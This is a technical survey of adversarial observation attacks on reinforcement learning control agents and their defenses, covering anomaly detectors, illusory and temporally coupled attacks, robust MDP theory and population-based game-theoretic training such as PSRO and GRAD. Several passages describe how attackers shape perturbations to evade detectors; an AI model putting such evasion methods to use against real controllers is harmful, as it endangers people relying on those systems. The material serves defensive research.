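*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced DEXTER, which computes features such as trends over a window of recent observations and looks for unusual values. DEXTER is designed to detect correlated noise, which a detector that predicts one step ahead can miss. It generally did better than PEDM on minor anomalies and worse on severe ones.

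In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026), Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew compared 15 detectors in six environments, with ten separately trained agents in each. They injected four kinds of fault: random noise, missing readings, a sudden shift in the readings and a stuck actuator. They measured the probability that a detector scores a step after the fault higher than the same step of a fault-free twin episode, so guessing gives 0.5. PEDM reached 0.917 and DEXTER 0.905. Their own detector, ACTI, reached 0.958 and took under a hundredth of PEDM's computing time.

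ACTI compares how likely a step is forwards and backwards in time, but a version that only looked forwards did as well. The improvement came mostly from averaging the score over the last 20 steps, and partly from comparing each score with what is normal at that point in the episode. This comparison matters because scores can drift upwards even in normal episodes. Eight of the 15 detectors seemed to find faults in clean episodes when the test compared late steps with early ones. Franzmeyer and colleagues avoided this error by measuring alarms on whole unattacked episodes, where they found the intended false-alarm rate of 3 per cent.

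None of these faults adapts to the detector, so the benchmark does not show how ACTI would perform against an illusory attacker. A more sensitive detector forces such an attacker to use a smaller κ and do less damage. No detector that relies only on the agent's readings and actions can detect an attack with κ = 0.

### Changing slowly is not the same as looking normal

The coupling bound ε̄ and the KL constraint both exclude a reading that flips from one extreme to the other at every step, at least where normal readings are smooth. But they differ on many other perturbations. In Hopper with ε̄ = 0.015, for example, an attacker could make the reported height drift upwards as fast as the coupling bound allows. At 0.008 seconds per step, the drift looks like an extra upward speed of about 1.9 units per second. The agent also observes its vertical speed, and the attacker can change that reading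 by at most ε = 0.075, so a detector that compares the two readings would find the mismatch within a few steps.

A constant offset passes both tests if the dynamics do not depend on the quantity being offset. For example, an altimeter that always reads too low by the same amount would pass, because a helicopter flies in much the same way at 200 and 300 feet. Only a comparison with a known height could expose the error.

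In the imaginary episode, by contrast, the perturbation may change smoothly, as it may with a constant delay, but it can grow as large as the range of possible states, far beyond any small ε.

In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of SHIFT, an attack on agents that see images. SHIFT uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to produce a realistic frame that fits the preceding ones but misleads the agent. SHIFT-O builds on the true history and might, for example, delete a pedestrian from a crossing. SHIFT-I continues the false history the agent has already seen, much like an illusory attack. They say that the original illusory attack does not scale to images.

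The table gives results on the Atari game Freeway, where an undefended agent scores 34.1 without an attack. The attacked agent used DP-DQN, a defense that itself uses a diffusion model to reconstruct the true image. The realism error measures how badly a network trained on normal frames reproduces the false frame.

| Attack | Agent's score | Realism error |
|---|---|---|
| PA-AD, per-step | 29.0 | 6.06 |
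| PA-AD, temporally coupled | 28.5 | 6.01 |
| SHIFT-O | 21.8 | 1.02 |
| SHIFT-I | 10.6 | 1.05 |

Coupling PA-AD's perturbations over time made the attack neither much stronger nor more realistic. With or without coupling, PA-AD adds noise of limited size, which the defense can remove. SHIFT changes the content of the image, so the defense has no noise to remove.

Later work sometimes uses "stealthy" for a weaker condition. The "illusory" attack among *CIVA*'s baselines only penalizes each frame's distance from a predicted one. *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) tests attacks on an agent that manages electricity use. It randomly splits each day's readings into two groups and measures how much the groups normally differ. One attack produced a smaller difference than any of these and still raised power consumption by nearly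 10 per cent. The test pools readings from different times, so it could pass a sequence whose order makes no physical sense.

### What the attacker must know and what the agent can do

An illusory attacker needs a good model of the environment, the true state at every step and, for the imaginary episode, a simulator that runs as fast as the agent acts. Training the illusory attacks took nearly twice as long as training the standard ones. An attacker without a model has to learn one first. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares how long this takes with how long the agent needs to learn to detect the attack. Its detector needs no model of the environment, yet its learning time grows at the same rate as that of detectors that have one. The detector also works against attackers that interfere only occasionally.

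The KL constraint describes an intelligent attacker that loses something when the agent detects it. A faulty sensor isn't avoiding detection, so its readings may violate the constraint from the first step. Even then, an alarm only helps if the agent has something safe to do, such as stopping or handing over to a person. An aircraft on its final approach has fewer options than a car, which can brake.

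Franzmeyer and colleagues also assume that the attacker can falsify any reward signal the agent receives. The defense by Liu and colleagues switches between policies according to the rewards received. To work against an imaginary episode, it needs rewards that the attacker cannot falsify, because the agent's own readings look normal.

Sun, Liu and colleagues note that a single true reading is enough to expose an attack like SHIFT-I, and Franzmeyer and colleagues recommend protecting some observation channels against interference. A reading used to check another has to come from an independent source. The position check on the *Rosco Poplar* failed to do this because it relied on the same faulty GPS unit as the position it was checking.

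## What does robust planning theory say about giving up independence between steps?

Operations researchers have studied a version of this question since the 1970s. They rarely know the transition probabilities of an MDP exactly, so they look for the policy that does best under the worst probabilities their data allow. By convention, an adversary called *nature* chooses those probabilities. If nature can choose independently in every state and at every step, the worst case is easy to compute, but it can be far worse than anything likely to happen.

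### How far the analogy with observation attacks goes

A robust MDP replaces the single transition function *p* with a set 𝒫 of possible ones. For Hopper, 𝒫 might contain one transition function for each plausible torso mass. The agent sees the true state and maximizes its return *R* under the worst member of the set:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P}\ R(\pi,P)$$

An observation attack on a fixed memoryless agent has the same structure as a robust planning problem. Each permitted report leads to one possible distribution over next states, and the attacker picks among these distributions as nature would. Under the per-step model, the attacker's options in one state do not depend on its choices in another.

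The analogy weakens when the agent can change its policy. Nature has the same options against every policy, but an attacker can only induce actions that the agent would take in some nearby state. For example, false observations can't affect an agent that ignores its observations, but a change in its own mass can. The agent in a robust MDP also knows its state, so the standard kind of robust MDP has a memoryless policy that is best from every starting state. An SA-MDP may have no such policy. Results about nature's choices therefore carry over to observation attacks more readily than guarantees for the agent do.

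### Rectangular uncertainty in two states

A set 𝒫 is *rectangular* if nature can choose the probabilities out of each state separately, so that any combination of permitted choices also belongs to 𝒫. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives an example with two states, here called L and R. The agent has only one action and earns 1 whenever it stays where it is. Let *q* be the probability that the next state is L. If nature can choose *q* separately in each state, the worst-case values satisfy

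$$V(L)=\min_{q}\ \bigl[q\,(1+\gamma V(L))+(1-q)\,\gamma V(R)\bigr]$$

$$V(R)=\min_{q}\ \bigl[q\,\gamma V(L)+(1-q)\,(1+\gamma V(R))\bigr]$$

Each minimum involves only nature's choice in that state, so a planner can find the worst case one state at a time, update the values and repeat. Nature sets *q* = 0 in L and *q* = 1 in R, so the agent moves at every step and earns no reward.

Now suppose that both states share one *q*, so any drift is towards the same side in both. The set is no longer rectangular, because nature can no longer combine its best choices, *q* = 0 in L and *q* = 1 in R. If it must keep the same value forever, its best choice is almost exactly 1/2. The agent then stays put about half the time, and with γ = 0.99 its return is about 50 out of a possible 100. The two equations above would still give 0.

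If nature may choose a new shared *q* at each step, it can alternate between 0 and 1, and the agent again earns nothing. Grand-Clément proves more generally that if nature sees the current state before choosing and may choose again at every step, any uncertainty set is equivalent to the smallest rectangular set that contains it. Memory does not help the agent against such an opponent.

Requiring nature to commit to one choice limits the harm it can do. It can also make memory useful, because the agent can learn about that choice from the states it reaches. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, the next state is again L with the same probability *q* from both states, but the agent now bets on whether it will stay or move. A correct bet on staying earns 0, a correct bet on moving earns 1, and any wrong bet earns −1. With γ = 0.99, the best memoryless policy guarantees a return of −33.3. An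 agent with memory can guarantee −25.2 by noting which state it reaches after one step and then betting as if that state were the more likely one.

### What planners lose without rectangularity

Grand-Clément proves that solving such equations state by state gives the correct worst-case return for every reward function, starting distribution and discount factor only if the set is rectangular after adding all mixtures of its members. A shared parameter may still be harmless for a particular reward function.

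Without rectangularity, even evaluating a fixed policy is NP-hard in general. One proof uses a map of *n* towns connected by one-way roads. The agent has no choices to make and earns 1 whenever it is in its home town. Nature sets the probability of taking each road to minimize the agent's return. The probabilities on the roads into each town must sum to 1, as must those on the roads out, so nature can't choose them independently for each town. Nature can push the return down to 1/(1 − γⁿ) only if some round trip visits every town exactly once, and deciding whether such a trip exists is NP-hard.

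Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2023) explain in *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* why planners still have a good reason to want non-rectangular sets. When transition probabilities are estimated from a large sample, the smallest regions that contain the true values with a given confidence are ellipsoids, which link the probabilities in different states. Standard methods solve the problem for the surrounding rectangular set, which produces overcautious policies. The paper offers two ways to evaluate a policy on the original set. A randomized search finds the exact worst case but is slow. A faster method finds an approximate worst case, with an error that depends on how far the set is from rectangular.

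A coupled observation attack is easier to handle than these problems, because adding the last perturbation to the state is enough to make dynamic programming work again. In the town example, nature's choice in one town restricts its choices in all the others, so a planner would have to add all of nature's earlier choices to the state.

### Tractable sets between the extremes

Grand-Clément discusses three classes of non-rectangular sets that planners can handle under extra assumptions.

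"Lightning does not strike twice" sets give every state its normal transition probabilities and let nature deviate from them in only a few states. If the planner counts the same state at different times as different states, this also limits how many steps can deviate. The planner adds the number of remaining deviations to the state, as it would for an attacker that may perturb at most Γ steps. At each step, it compares the worst outcome with and without a deviation. This works if the agent can see when nature deviates. Suppose the agent in the two-state example always stays put unless nature forces it to move, which nature can do ten times. With γ = 0.99, nature does best to use all ten moves at the start, which lowers the return from 100 to 90.4. With no limit, nature could lower the return to 0.

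In a *k*-rectangular set, nature's choices in some states may restrict its options in the others, but the set of remaining options can take at most *k* different forms. The planner adds the current form to the state, which multiplies the number of states by at most *k*. A rectangular set has *k* = 1, because choices in one state never restrict the others. A limit of ten deviations gives *k* = 11, because only the number left, from 0 to 10, matters. If both states in the example share a *q* with ten possible values, *k* is 10, but if *q* can take any value between 0 and 1, no finite *k* is large enough.

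Factor-matrix sets assume that a few shared distributions *w*ᵢ determine where the agent goes from every state:

$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{r}u_i(s,a)\,w_i(s')$$

The planner knows the weights *u*ᵢ, and nature chooses each *w*ᵢ separately. The shared *q* in the two-state example corresponds to a single factor. These sets are easy to handle if the reward depends only on the current state and action. Nature then does the most harm by making every factor lead to low-value states, whatever the agent's current state, so the planner needs only one minimization per factor.

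If the reward also depends on the next state, nature's aims can conflict, as in the two-state example. Grand-Clément proves that evaluating a fixed policy is then NP-hard even with a single factor. The proof, which Grand-Clément used ChatGPT to find, can be pictured with a group of people. At each step, nature draws one person's name at random, always from the same distribution. The agent earns 1 unless the last two names belong to different people who know each other. Nature minimizes the return by drawing uniformly from the largest set of people who all know each other. With γ = 1/2, the return is then 1 divided by the size of that set, which is NP-hard to find.

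### Time-constrained robust MDPs

Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, apply a limit on the rate of change to simulated robots. A vector ψ of physical parameters, such as masses and friction, determines all the transition probabilities, and nature can change it only gradually:

$$\|\psi_{t+1}-\psi_t\|\le L$$

One example is a pendulum whose rod slowly wears or stretches. Under the rectangular assumption, the pendulum's mass and length at one step could be unrelated to those at the step before.

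In the two-state example, suppose *q* can change by at most 0.2 per step and nature sees the current state. Nature can then use *q* = 0.4 in L and *q* = 0.6 in R. The agent stays put 40 per cent of the time and gets a return of 40 with γ = 0.99. Nature may have a better strategy, so the worst case is at most 40, compared with about 50 when *q* is fixed and 0 when *q* can change freely.

As with coupled attackers, the solution is to enlarge the state. Nature chooses a change *b* of size at most *L*, and the value depends on both *s* and ψ:

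$$V(s,\psi)=\max_\pi\ \min_{\|b\|\le L}\ \mathbb E\bigl[r(s,a)+\gamma V(s',\psi+b)\bigr]$$

Zouitine and colleagues prove that applying this equation repeatedly converges to a single solution, without any rectangularity assumption. This requires an agent that can observe ψ. They therefore train three versions, which differ in what the agent observes:

- Oracle-TC sees the state and the true parameters.
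- Stacked-TC sees the current state, the previous state and the previous action, from which it may be able to infer the parameters.
- Vanilla TC sees only the current state.

For the last two, they prove only that the worst-case return changes gradually over time. If the transition probabilities change by at most *L*ₚ per step and the rewards stay the same, the worst-case return changes by at most γ*L*ₚ/(1 − γ)² per step. At γ = 0.99, that is 9,900*L*ₚ. Even with *L*ₚ = 0.001, the bound reaches 99 after ten steps. Their theorem assumes rewards between 0 and 1, so the return can never exceed 100, and by then the bound allows almost any change. The theorem also doesn't show that training finds a good policy.

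They also argue that the limit need not reduce robustness, because nature's best response to a memoryless agent is a choice that never changes. That argument requires a rectangular uncertainty set, and uncertainty about a robot's mass isn't rectangular because the mass affects every state at once. In the two-state example, the agent gets 50 instead of 0 when *q* never changes.

### Results on simulated robots

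Zouitine and colleagues varied three parameters for each robot. For Hopper, these were the ground friction and the masses of the torso and thigh. They scaled each parameter to run from 0 to 1 and set *L* = 0.001, so a parameter takes at least a whole episode of 1,000 steps to cross its range. In Liang and colleagues' observation attacks, an error can cross its range in ten steps.

The comparison includes four other agents that see only the current state. TD3 is a standard algorithm that trains on the normal robot. Domain randomization trains on parameters drawn at random from their whole range. M2TD3 trains against the most harmful parameters, with no limit on how fast they change. RARL, an older method, also trains against an opponent without such a limit. The time-constrained agents in the table add the limit *L* to M2TD3.

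The first number in each cell is the reward when a newly trained opponent changes the parameters slowly. The second is the lowest reward over a grid of 1,000 parameter settings, each held constant throughout the episode. All figures are averages over ten separately trained agents. The table omits RARL, which scored below M2TD3 on both measures for all four robots.

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
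|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 2,259; −124 | 1,808; −546 | 777; 69 | 1,893; 114 |
| Domain randomization | 7,247; 20 | 4,986; 2,211 | 1,642; 245 | 4,380; 1,318 |
| M2TD3 | 5,622; 2,323 | 3,671; 2,032 | 1,120; 274 | 4,078; 2,214 |
| Vanilla TC | 7,181; −271 | 6,516; 3,287 | 2,511; 333 | 4,964; 2,604 |
| Stacked-TC | 6,502; −243 | 6,377; 3,467 | 3,047; 289 | 5,724; 2,476 |
| Oracle-TC | 7,268; 121 | 7,507; 4,273 | 3,386; 169 | 5,344; 711 |

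Under slow changes, vanilla TC outscored M2TD3 on all four robots, by 22 per cent on Walker2d and by more than a factor of two on Hopper. The effect of the limit is clearer when both agents see the true parameters. Zouitine and colleagues trained an M2TD3 agent that sees them, as Oracle-TC does, but faces an opponent that can change them at will. It scored 3,521 on HalfCheetah and 1,241 on Hopper, less than half of Oracle-TC's scores. Preparing for sudden changes therefore substantially lowered scores when the changes were slow.

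Results were less favourable under the constant settings. Vanilla TC kept its lead over M2TD3 on three robots, but on Ant it fell to −271 while M2TD3 still scored 2,323. Domain randomization also did badly on Ant, so it and vanilla TC may have sacrificed performance on extreme bodies to do better on typical ones.

The slow-change scores are also much higher than those for the worst constant setting. An opponent free to choose the starting parameters could pick that setting and never change it, so the opponent in the slow-change test probably either started from less harmful values or did not become strong enough in training. Liang and colleagues' definition of temporal coupling, by contrast, allows the first perturbation to be anything within ε.

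Zouitine and colleagues report an improvement of up to 2.9 times over the baselines. They average scores over five robots on a scale where TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1, so this does not mean 2.9 times the reward. Hopper raises the average because M2TD3 barely beats TD3 there. On HumanoidStandup, M2TD3's unscaled score is lower than TD3's, so the scale makes little sense for that robot.

Stacked-TC, which sees one earlier step, beat vanilla TC on Hopper and Walker2d but not on Ant or HalfCheetah. Zouitine and colleagues also ran tests in which the parameters followed fixed patterns or changed at random by up to 0.1 per step, a hundred times the limit in training. In every test, a time-constrained agent had the best score among agents without access to ψ on at least four of the five robots. TC and M2TD3 both took about 16 hours to train, so the limit did not slow training.

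Training requires access to ψ even if the trained agent never sees it. That access is easy to get in a simulator but harder on a real machine. Oracle-TC has no useful counterpart for observation attacks, because an agent that could see the perturbation would subtract it. Stacked-TC is closer to an attacked agent's situation, but it receives accurate readings, so it can observe how a heavier torso changes the robot's movement. A constant offset in a reading, like that of the helicopter's altimeter, may have no effect that the agent can detect.

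## How does game-theoretic training against coupled attackers work?

An agent that cannot detect a constant offset has to be ready for offsets in either direction. Alternating training, as in ATLA, exposes the agent to one attacker at a time, each replacing the last. The agent may then learn to withstand the latest attacker but forget how to handle earlier ones.

Suppose a robot has only two policies, A1 and A2. A coupled attacker also has two. V1 makes the reported height drift upwards, and V2 makes it drift downwards. The table gives the robot's average reward per episode.

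| | V1 | V2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| A2 | 1,500 | 2,500 |

If training starts with A1, the attacker's best response is V2, which cuts the reward to 1,000. The agent then does best with A2, which earns 2,500. The attacker switches to V1, which cuts the reward to 1,500, and the agent returns to A1, which earns 3,000. This cycle repeats indefinitely, even though each step is a best response. If training stops after the agent's turn, the agent's score of 2,500 or 3,000 looks good, but a new attacker can cut it to 1,500 or 1,000, respectively.

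An agent that picks a policy at random before each episode does better. If it plays A1 with probability 1/3 and A2 otherwise, it earns 2,000 on average against either attacker. An attacker that plays V1 and V2 equally often limits either agent policy to the same average. Neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, so these two mixed strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

### Evidence that one attacker is not enough

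ATLA's networks change gradually, so they don't have to jump between two policies as in the table. But ATLA doesn't keep earlier attackers to train against, so the agent can forget how to resist them. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) describes the same problem in self-play, where an agent trains against its own current version. The agent can cycle, improving against one opponent while getting worse against another.

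The problem also appears with simulated robots. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) studies attackers that change the agent's actions instead of its observations. It gives the example of a robot walking east in a wind from the north or south. If the robot trains against a single attacker that always applies a north wind, it learns to push back against that wind and may lose its balance when the wind stops.

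They tested this by swapping attackers between separate training runs. Agents trained against one attacker did well against it and very badly against attackers from other runs. Agents trained against three attackers, with one drawn at random for each episode, generally held up. When they changed Hopper's friction and mass, agents trained with three attackers earned an average reward of 2,039, compared with 1,094 for one attacker and 1,182 for none. On a second set of altered Hoppers, using more than three attackers didn't improve results further, perhaps because each attacker then got less training.

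A wind farm study with a temporally coupled attacker gives more mixed evidence. In *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026) trained a controller that turns one turbine slightly out of the wind so that its wake misses the turbine behind. The attacker falsifies the measured wind speed, wind direction, turbine angle and power. Each error starts at zero and can change by at most a tenth of its maximum size every ten seconds, so moving from one extreme to the other takes at least 200 seconds.

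With alternating training, the controller's performance without errors fell and recovered from round to round, and by the ninth round the controller could no longer work without errors. Training against a uniform draw from all earlier attackers preserved error-free performance better, but it too failed after the eighth round. Alternating training nevertheless produced the most robust controller. In its worst case, that controller produced 7.9 per cent more power than turbines without steering, while a controller trained on random errors lost 39 per cent.

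Quick and colleagues warn that results vary a great deal between training runs. For each method, they picked the best controller by testing the candidates against every attacker that method had produced, so alternating training did benefit from a collection of attackers, but only for selection. The result also suggests that keeping old attackers is not enough if all of them get equal weight, since the agent then trains as much against obsolete attackers as against dangerous ones.

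### Double oracle and PSRO

The *double oracle* algorithm, published in 2003, keeps every policy and calculates how much weight each deserves. It starts with a few policies for each side and repeats three steps:

1. Solve the game as if these policies were the only ones, which gives an equilibrium mixture for each side.
2. For each side, find the best response to the opponent's mixture among all possible policies. The procedure that finds it is the "oracle".
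3. Add both best responses to the collection.

The algorithm stops when neither side can find anything better than what it already has.

The first step is easy. Let *U*ᵢⱼ be the average reward of agent policy *i* against attacker *j*, and *x*ᵢ the probability that the agent plays policy *i*. The agent wants the largest reward *w* that it can be sure of against every attacker in the table:

$$\max_{x,\,w}\ w\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_i x_i\,U_{ij}\ge w\ \text{ for every } j,\qquad \sum_i x_i=1,\qquad x_i\ge 0$$

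This is a linear program, which a computer solves quickly even for hundreds of policies.

Old attackers stay in the table as columns. If a new agent policy is weak against one of them, that attacker's column contains a low number for the policy, and the next solution gives the attacker more weight or the policy less. This is how the population avoids the cycle above. Once the table contains A1, A2, V1 and V2, the solution is the mixture worth 2,000.

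A robot has too many possible policies to search exhaustively. Policy Space Response Oracles (PSRO), introduced by Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore trains each best response with deep reinforcement learning and estimates the payoffs by simulation. Alternating best responses is the special case of PSRO in which the newest opponent gets all the weight. PSRO greatly outperformed self-play in the cyclic games of *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*.

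PSRO suits coupled attackers because it doesn't depend on the form of the attacker's constraint, whereas WocaR relies on the per-step model. PSRO needs only attackers that satisfy the constraint, along with the rewards that agents earn against them. Replacing the per-step model with a coupled one changes only how PSRO trains new attackers.

### GRAD step by step

GRAD (Game-theoretic Response approach for Adversarial Defense) applies PSRO to robots under attack. Liang and colleagues treat the attack as a zero-sum game, in which the attacker gains whatever the agent loses. The algorithm works as follows:

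1. *Payoff table.* Start with an initial set of agents and attackers, and measure the average reward for each pairing.
2. *Equilibrium mixture.* Solve the table to get one mixture over the agents and another over the attackers.
3. *New agent.* Train an agent on episodes in which the attacker is a fixed policy drawn from the attacker mixture. The agent learns from the altered observations, its own actions and the true rewards.
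4. *New attacker.* Train a PA-AD attacker against agents drawn from the agent mixture. The agents are frozen, and every perturbation must respect both ε and ε̄.
5. *Missing entries.* Add the two new policies to the collection, simulate the pairings that the table lacks, and solve it again.
6. *Stopping.* Return to step 3 unless the new policies gain too little over the current mixtures.

GRAD returns the final mixtures. In steps 3 and 4, both sides respond to the mixtures from the previous round, so the new attacker does not train against the new agent until the table is updated.

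Both the agent and the attacker can benefit from memory. In step 3, the agent does not know which attacker it faces, but it can look for clues during the episode, such as readings that drift upwards faster than its movements would cause. An attacker that faces a mixture of agents can likewise work out which one it faces by watching how the robot moves.

### A round on the toy table

Suppose GRAD has reached the equilibrium above, in which the agent plays A1 one time in three. The agent trained in the next round finds nothing that earns more than 2,000 against the attacker mixture. The new attacker, V3, is more successful. It holds A1 to 1,800 and A2 to 1,200, so the agent's mixture earns only 1,400 against it:

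$$\tfrac13\cdot 1800+\tfrac23\cdot 1200=1400$$

The 2,000 was therefore a guarantee only against V1 and V2. *Exploitability* measures how far a pair of mixtures is from an equilibrium of the full game. With σₐ for the agent's mixture, σᵥ for the attacker's and *u* for the agent's average reward, it is

$$e(\sigma_a,\sigma_v)=\max_{\pi}u(\pi,\sigma_v)-\min_{\nu}u(\sigma_a,\nu)$$

The first term is the most that any agent can earn against the attacker's mixture. The second is the least that the agent's mixture can earn against any attacker. The two are equal at an equilibrium. Assuming that training found the best possible policies, they are 2,000 and 1,400 here, so the exploitability is 600.

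GRAD adds a column for V3 and solves the table again:

| | V1 | V2 | V3 | Weight in the new mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 1,800 | 62% |
| A2 | 1,500 | 2,500 | 1,200 | 38% |
| Weight in the new mixture | 0% | 29% | 71% | |

V3 harms both agent policies more than V1 does, so the attacker drops V1. If the agent plays A1 with probability *x*, it earns 2,500 − 1,500*x* against V2 and 1,200 + 600*x* against V3. These are equal at *x* = 13/21, or about 62 per cent, and the agent then earns about 1,571 against either. The new mixture gives up some reward against V2 to earn more against V3.

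The value can also rise. Suppose the next round produces an agent A3 that earns 2,400 against V1, 1,700 against V2 and 2,000 against V3. Against the attacker's current mixture it earns about 1,914, above the current value of 1,571. The next solution plays A3 about 81 per cent of the time and A2 otherwise, drops A1, and raises the value to 1,850. This value measures how well the agent does against the attackers found so far, so a new attacker may lower it again.

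V1 now has no weight, so new agents will not train against it. Lanctot and colleagues point out that policies trained only against equilibrium mixtures can do badly in parts of the game that those mixtures never reach. They address this by giving every policy in the population a minimum probability. Even without this minimum, if a later agent is weak against V1, its entry in V1's column will be low, and V1 can regain weight.

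Errors in the table change the mixture only slightly. If simulation estimated A1's reward against V3 as 1,900 instead of 1,800, the agent would play A1 59 per cent of the time, and its true worst-case reward would be about 1,555 instead of 1,571.

### Using the mixture after training

A fixed equilibrium mixture earns less than it could when the actual attacker is weak. Against V1 alone, the 62–38 mixture earns about 2,429, while A1 alone would earn 3,000. Liu and colleagues' policy-switching defense can adapt to a weak attacker because it draws a policy at random before each episode, favoring policies that have earned more.

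An agent that adapts its choice of policy between episodes can bound its average loss relative to the best single policy in the population, even if the attacker changes between episodes. With two policies, this average loss is at most 24 per cent of the highest possible return after 100 episodes, and 2.4 per cent after 10,000. In the long run, the agent earns at least the table's equilibrium value on average, because some policy in the population does that well against the attackers the agent has met. The fixed mixture is safer for an agent that has to survive its first few episodes.

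### The convergence result

Liang and colleagues prove that GRAD converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium when episodes have limited length and the number of discrete actions is fixed. The proof assumes that training finds near-exact best responses.

The first part concerns the stopping rule. GRAD cannot compute the true exploitability, because it doesn't know the best possible responses. It can only measure how much the policies it has trained gain. Suppose each trained response earns within η/4 of the best possible one. If GRAD stops when the measured exploitability is below η/2, the true value is below

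$$\frac{\eta}{2}+\frac{\eta}{4}+\frac{\eta}{4}=\eta$$

Neither side can then gain more than η by changing its strategy. For example, keeping that gain below 200 points of reward requires each trained policy to be within 50 points of the best possible one and the measured exploitability to be below 100.

The second part shows that GRAD eventually stops. If both new policies were already in the table, neither could beat the table's equilibrium, so the measured exploitability would be zero or less and GRAD would stop. Every round before GRAD stops therefore adds at least one new deterministic policy. There are finitely many of these, so the rounds must end. In the worst case, the table contains every deterministic policy, and its equilibrium is an equilibrium of the whole game.

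The proof does not use the coupling bound, so it also applies to per-step attackers. It requires finitely many observations as well as finitely many actions, because a policy must specify how to act after every possible history.

The number of deterministic policies is finite but can be enormous. For example, an agent with two possible readings, two actions and episodes of ten steps can encounter 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 histories of readings. It can choose either action after each one, so it has 2²⁰⁴⁶ deterministic policies, or about 10⁶¹⁶.

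### Where the guarantee stops

The robots in GRAD's experiments have continuous observations and torques, so the number of deterministic policies is infinite and the second part of the proof does not apply. The first part also fails in practice, because reinforcement learning gives no bound on how far a trained policy is from the best response.

*Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026), which uses a simulated game, has the same difficulty and calls its result an "empirical equilibrium". Its algorithm stops when a new policy improves the value of the game by less than a chosen threshold. This may mean that no better policy exists, or that training failed to find one. The exact solver in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) can distinguish these cases, but only in small games.

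Liang and colleagues check their agents by training new attackers from scratch against them. This method can prove that an agent is weak, but not that it is strong. In these tests, GRAD scored higher than the earlier defenses under coupled attacks, as the next section describes.

Even with perfect best responses, double oracle can be extremely slow. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, illustrate this with a game in which two players each name a number. The higher number wins one point, or two points if it is exactly one higher. Both players should name the highest number allowed. But if the highest number in the opponent's collection of strategies is 7, the best response is never above 8, so each round raises the maximum by at most one.

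The players can choose their numbers one binary digit at a time. With 20 digits, the game needs only a small number of states, but the players can choose from more than a million numbers. From a random start, double oracle then needs at least 350,000 rounds on average, although each player's equilibrium strategy is a single policy.

Zhang and Sandholm also note that tens or hundreds of rounds are usually enough in practice, even in very large games. Nobody has shown which kind of game a coupled attack on a robot resembles. If each new policy took a million steps to train, ten million steps would be enough for only five rounds of two policies each.

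Stopping early is also risky because exploitability can rise between rounds. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three strategies. The second beats the first by one point, the third beats the second by two points, and the first and third tie. If both players know only the first strategy, each could gain one point by switching to the second, so exploitability is 2. Double oracle then adds the second strategy and plays it all the time. Each player could now gain two points by switching to the third, so exploitability rises to 4.

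Their alternative chooses the mixture that does best against an opponent free to use any strategy, including those not yet in the population. In the example, it plays the first strategy two thirds of the time and the second one third, and the exploitability falls to 4/3. With exact calculations, exploitability never rises from one round to the next. The version for large games, Anytime PSRO, keeps training an opponent against the mixture while adjusting the mixture's weights. This version lacks that guarantee, but exploitability tended not to rise in their experiments.

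The same idea would apply to GRAD. In the toy table, a mixture chosen this way would have accounted for V3 before V3 joined the population. Finding such a mixture requires a strong attacker for every candidate, which takes most of the method's computation.

### Networks, schedule and cost

Agents and attackers in GRAD use the same network architecture, an LSTM layer with 64 units between an input layer and an output layer, and all train with PPO. Over the first half of training, ε and ε̄ rise from zero to their full values so that the agent can learn to walk before it faces strong attacks.

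| | Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah | Ant, Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps for GRAD | 10 million | 20 million |
| Time on one V100 GPU | about 20 hours | about 40 hours |

Liang and colleagues trained ten agents for each setting and reported the median one, so a full set of results for one kind of attack on the five robots takes about 1,400 GPU-hours on the V100, a data-center processor that Nvidia introduced in 2017. Training took so much computing time that they first tuned the training settings on a much simpler task, balancing an inverted pendulum.

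The ATLA baselines trained for only 2 or 10 million steps, depending on the task, so some of GRAD's advantage may come from more training rather than from the population. Liang and colleagues name the number of rounds as the method's main limitation, and they have not extended GRAD to agents that see images.

### Faster versions from 2025 and 2026

Filling in the payoff table can take up much of the running time. If a simulator needs 100 episodes of 1,000 steps to estimate one entry, a table of ten agents and ten attackers requires ten million steps, as many as GRAD's whole training run on Hopper. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Simulation-Free PSRO* that these simulations are the main bottleneck in PSRO, and they developed a version without them. It also keeps only a limited "window" of strategies and removes one when the window is full.

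Removing strategies could bring back the forgetting that the population was meant to prevent. In the toy table, V1 has no weight after V3 arrives, so it is an obvious candidate for removal. If a later agent became weak against V1, the weakness would not appear in the table until training found a similar attacker again.

*Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) makes the best responses more efficient to train by drawing on shared experience.

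*Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) improves how the mixture changes when a new policy is added. Many versions of PSRO solve the table approximately, by simulating many rounds of play and raising the weights of policies that do well. Some reset all weights to be equal whenever a policy is added, which discards what they have learned about the existing policies.

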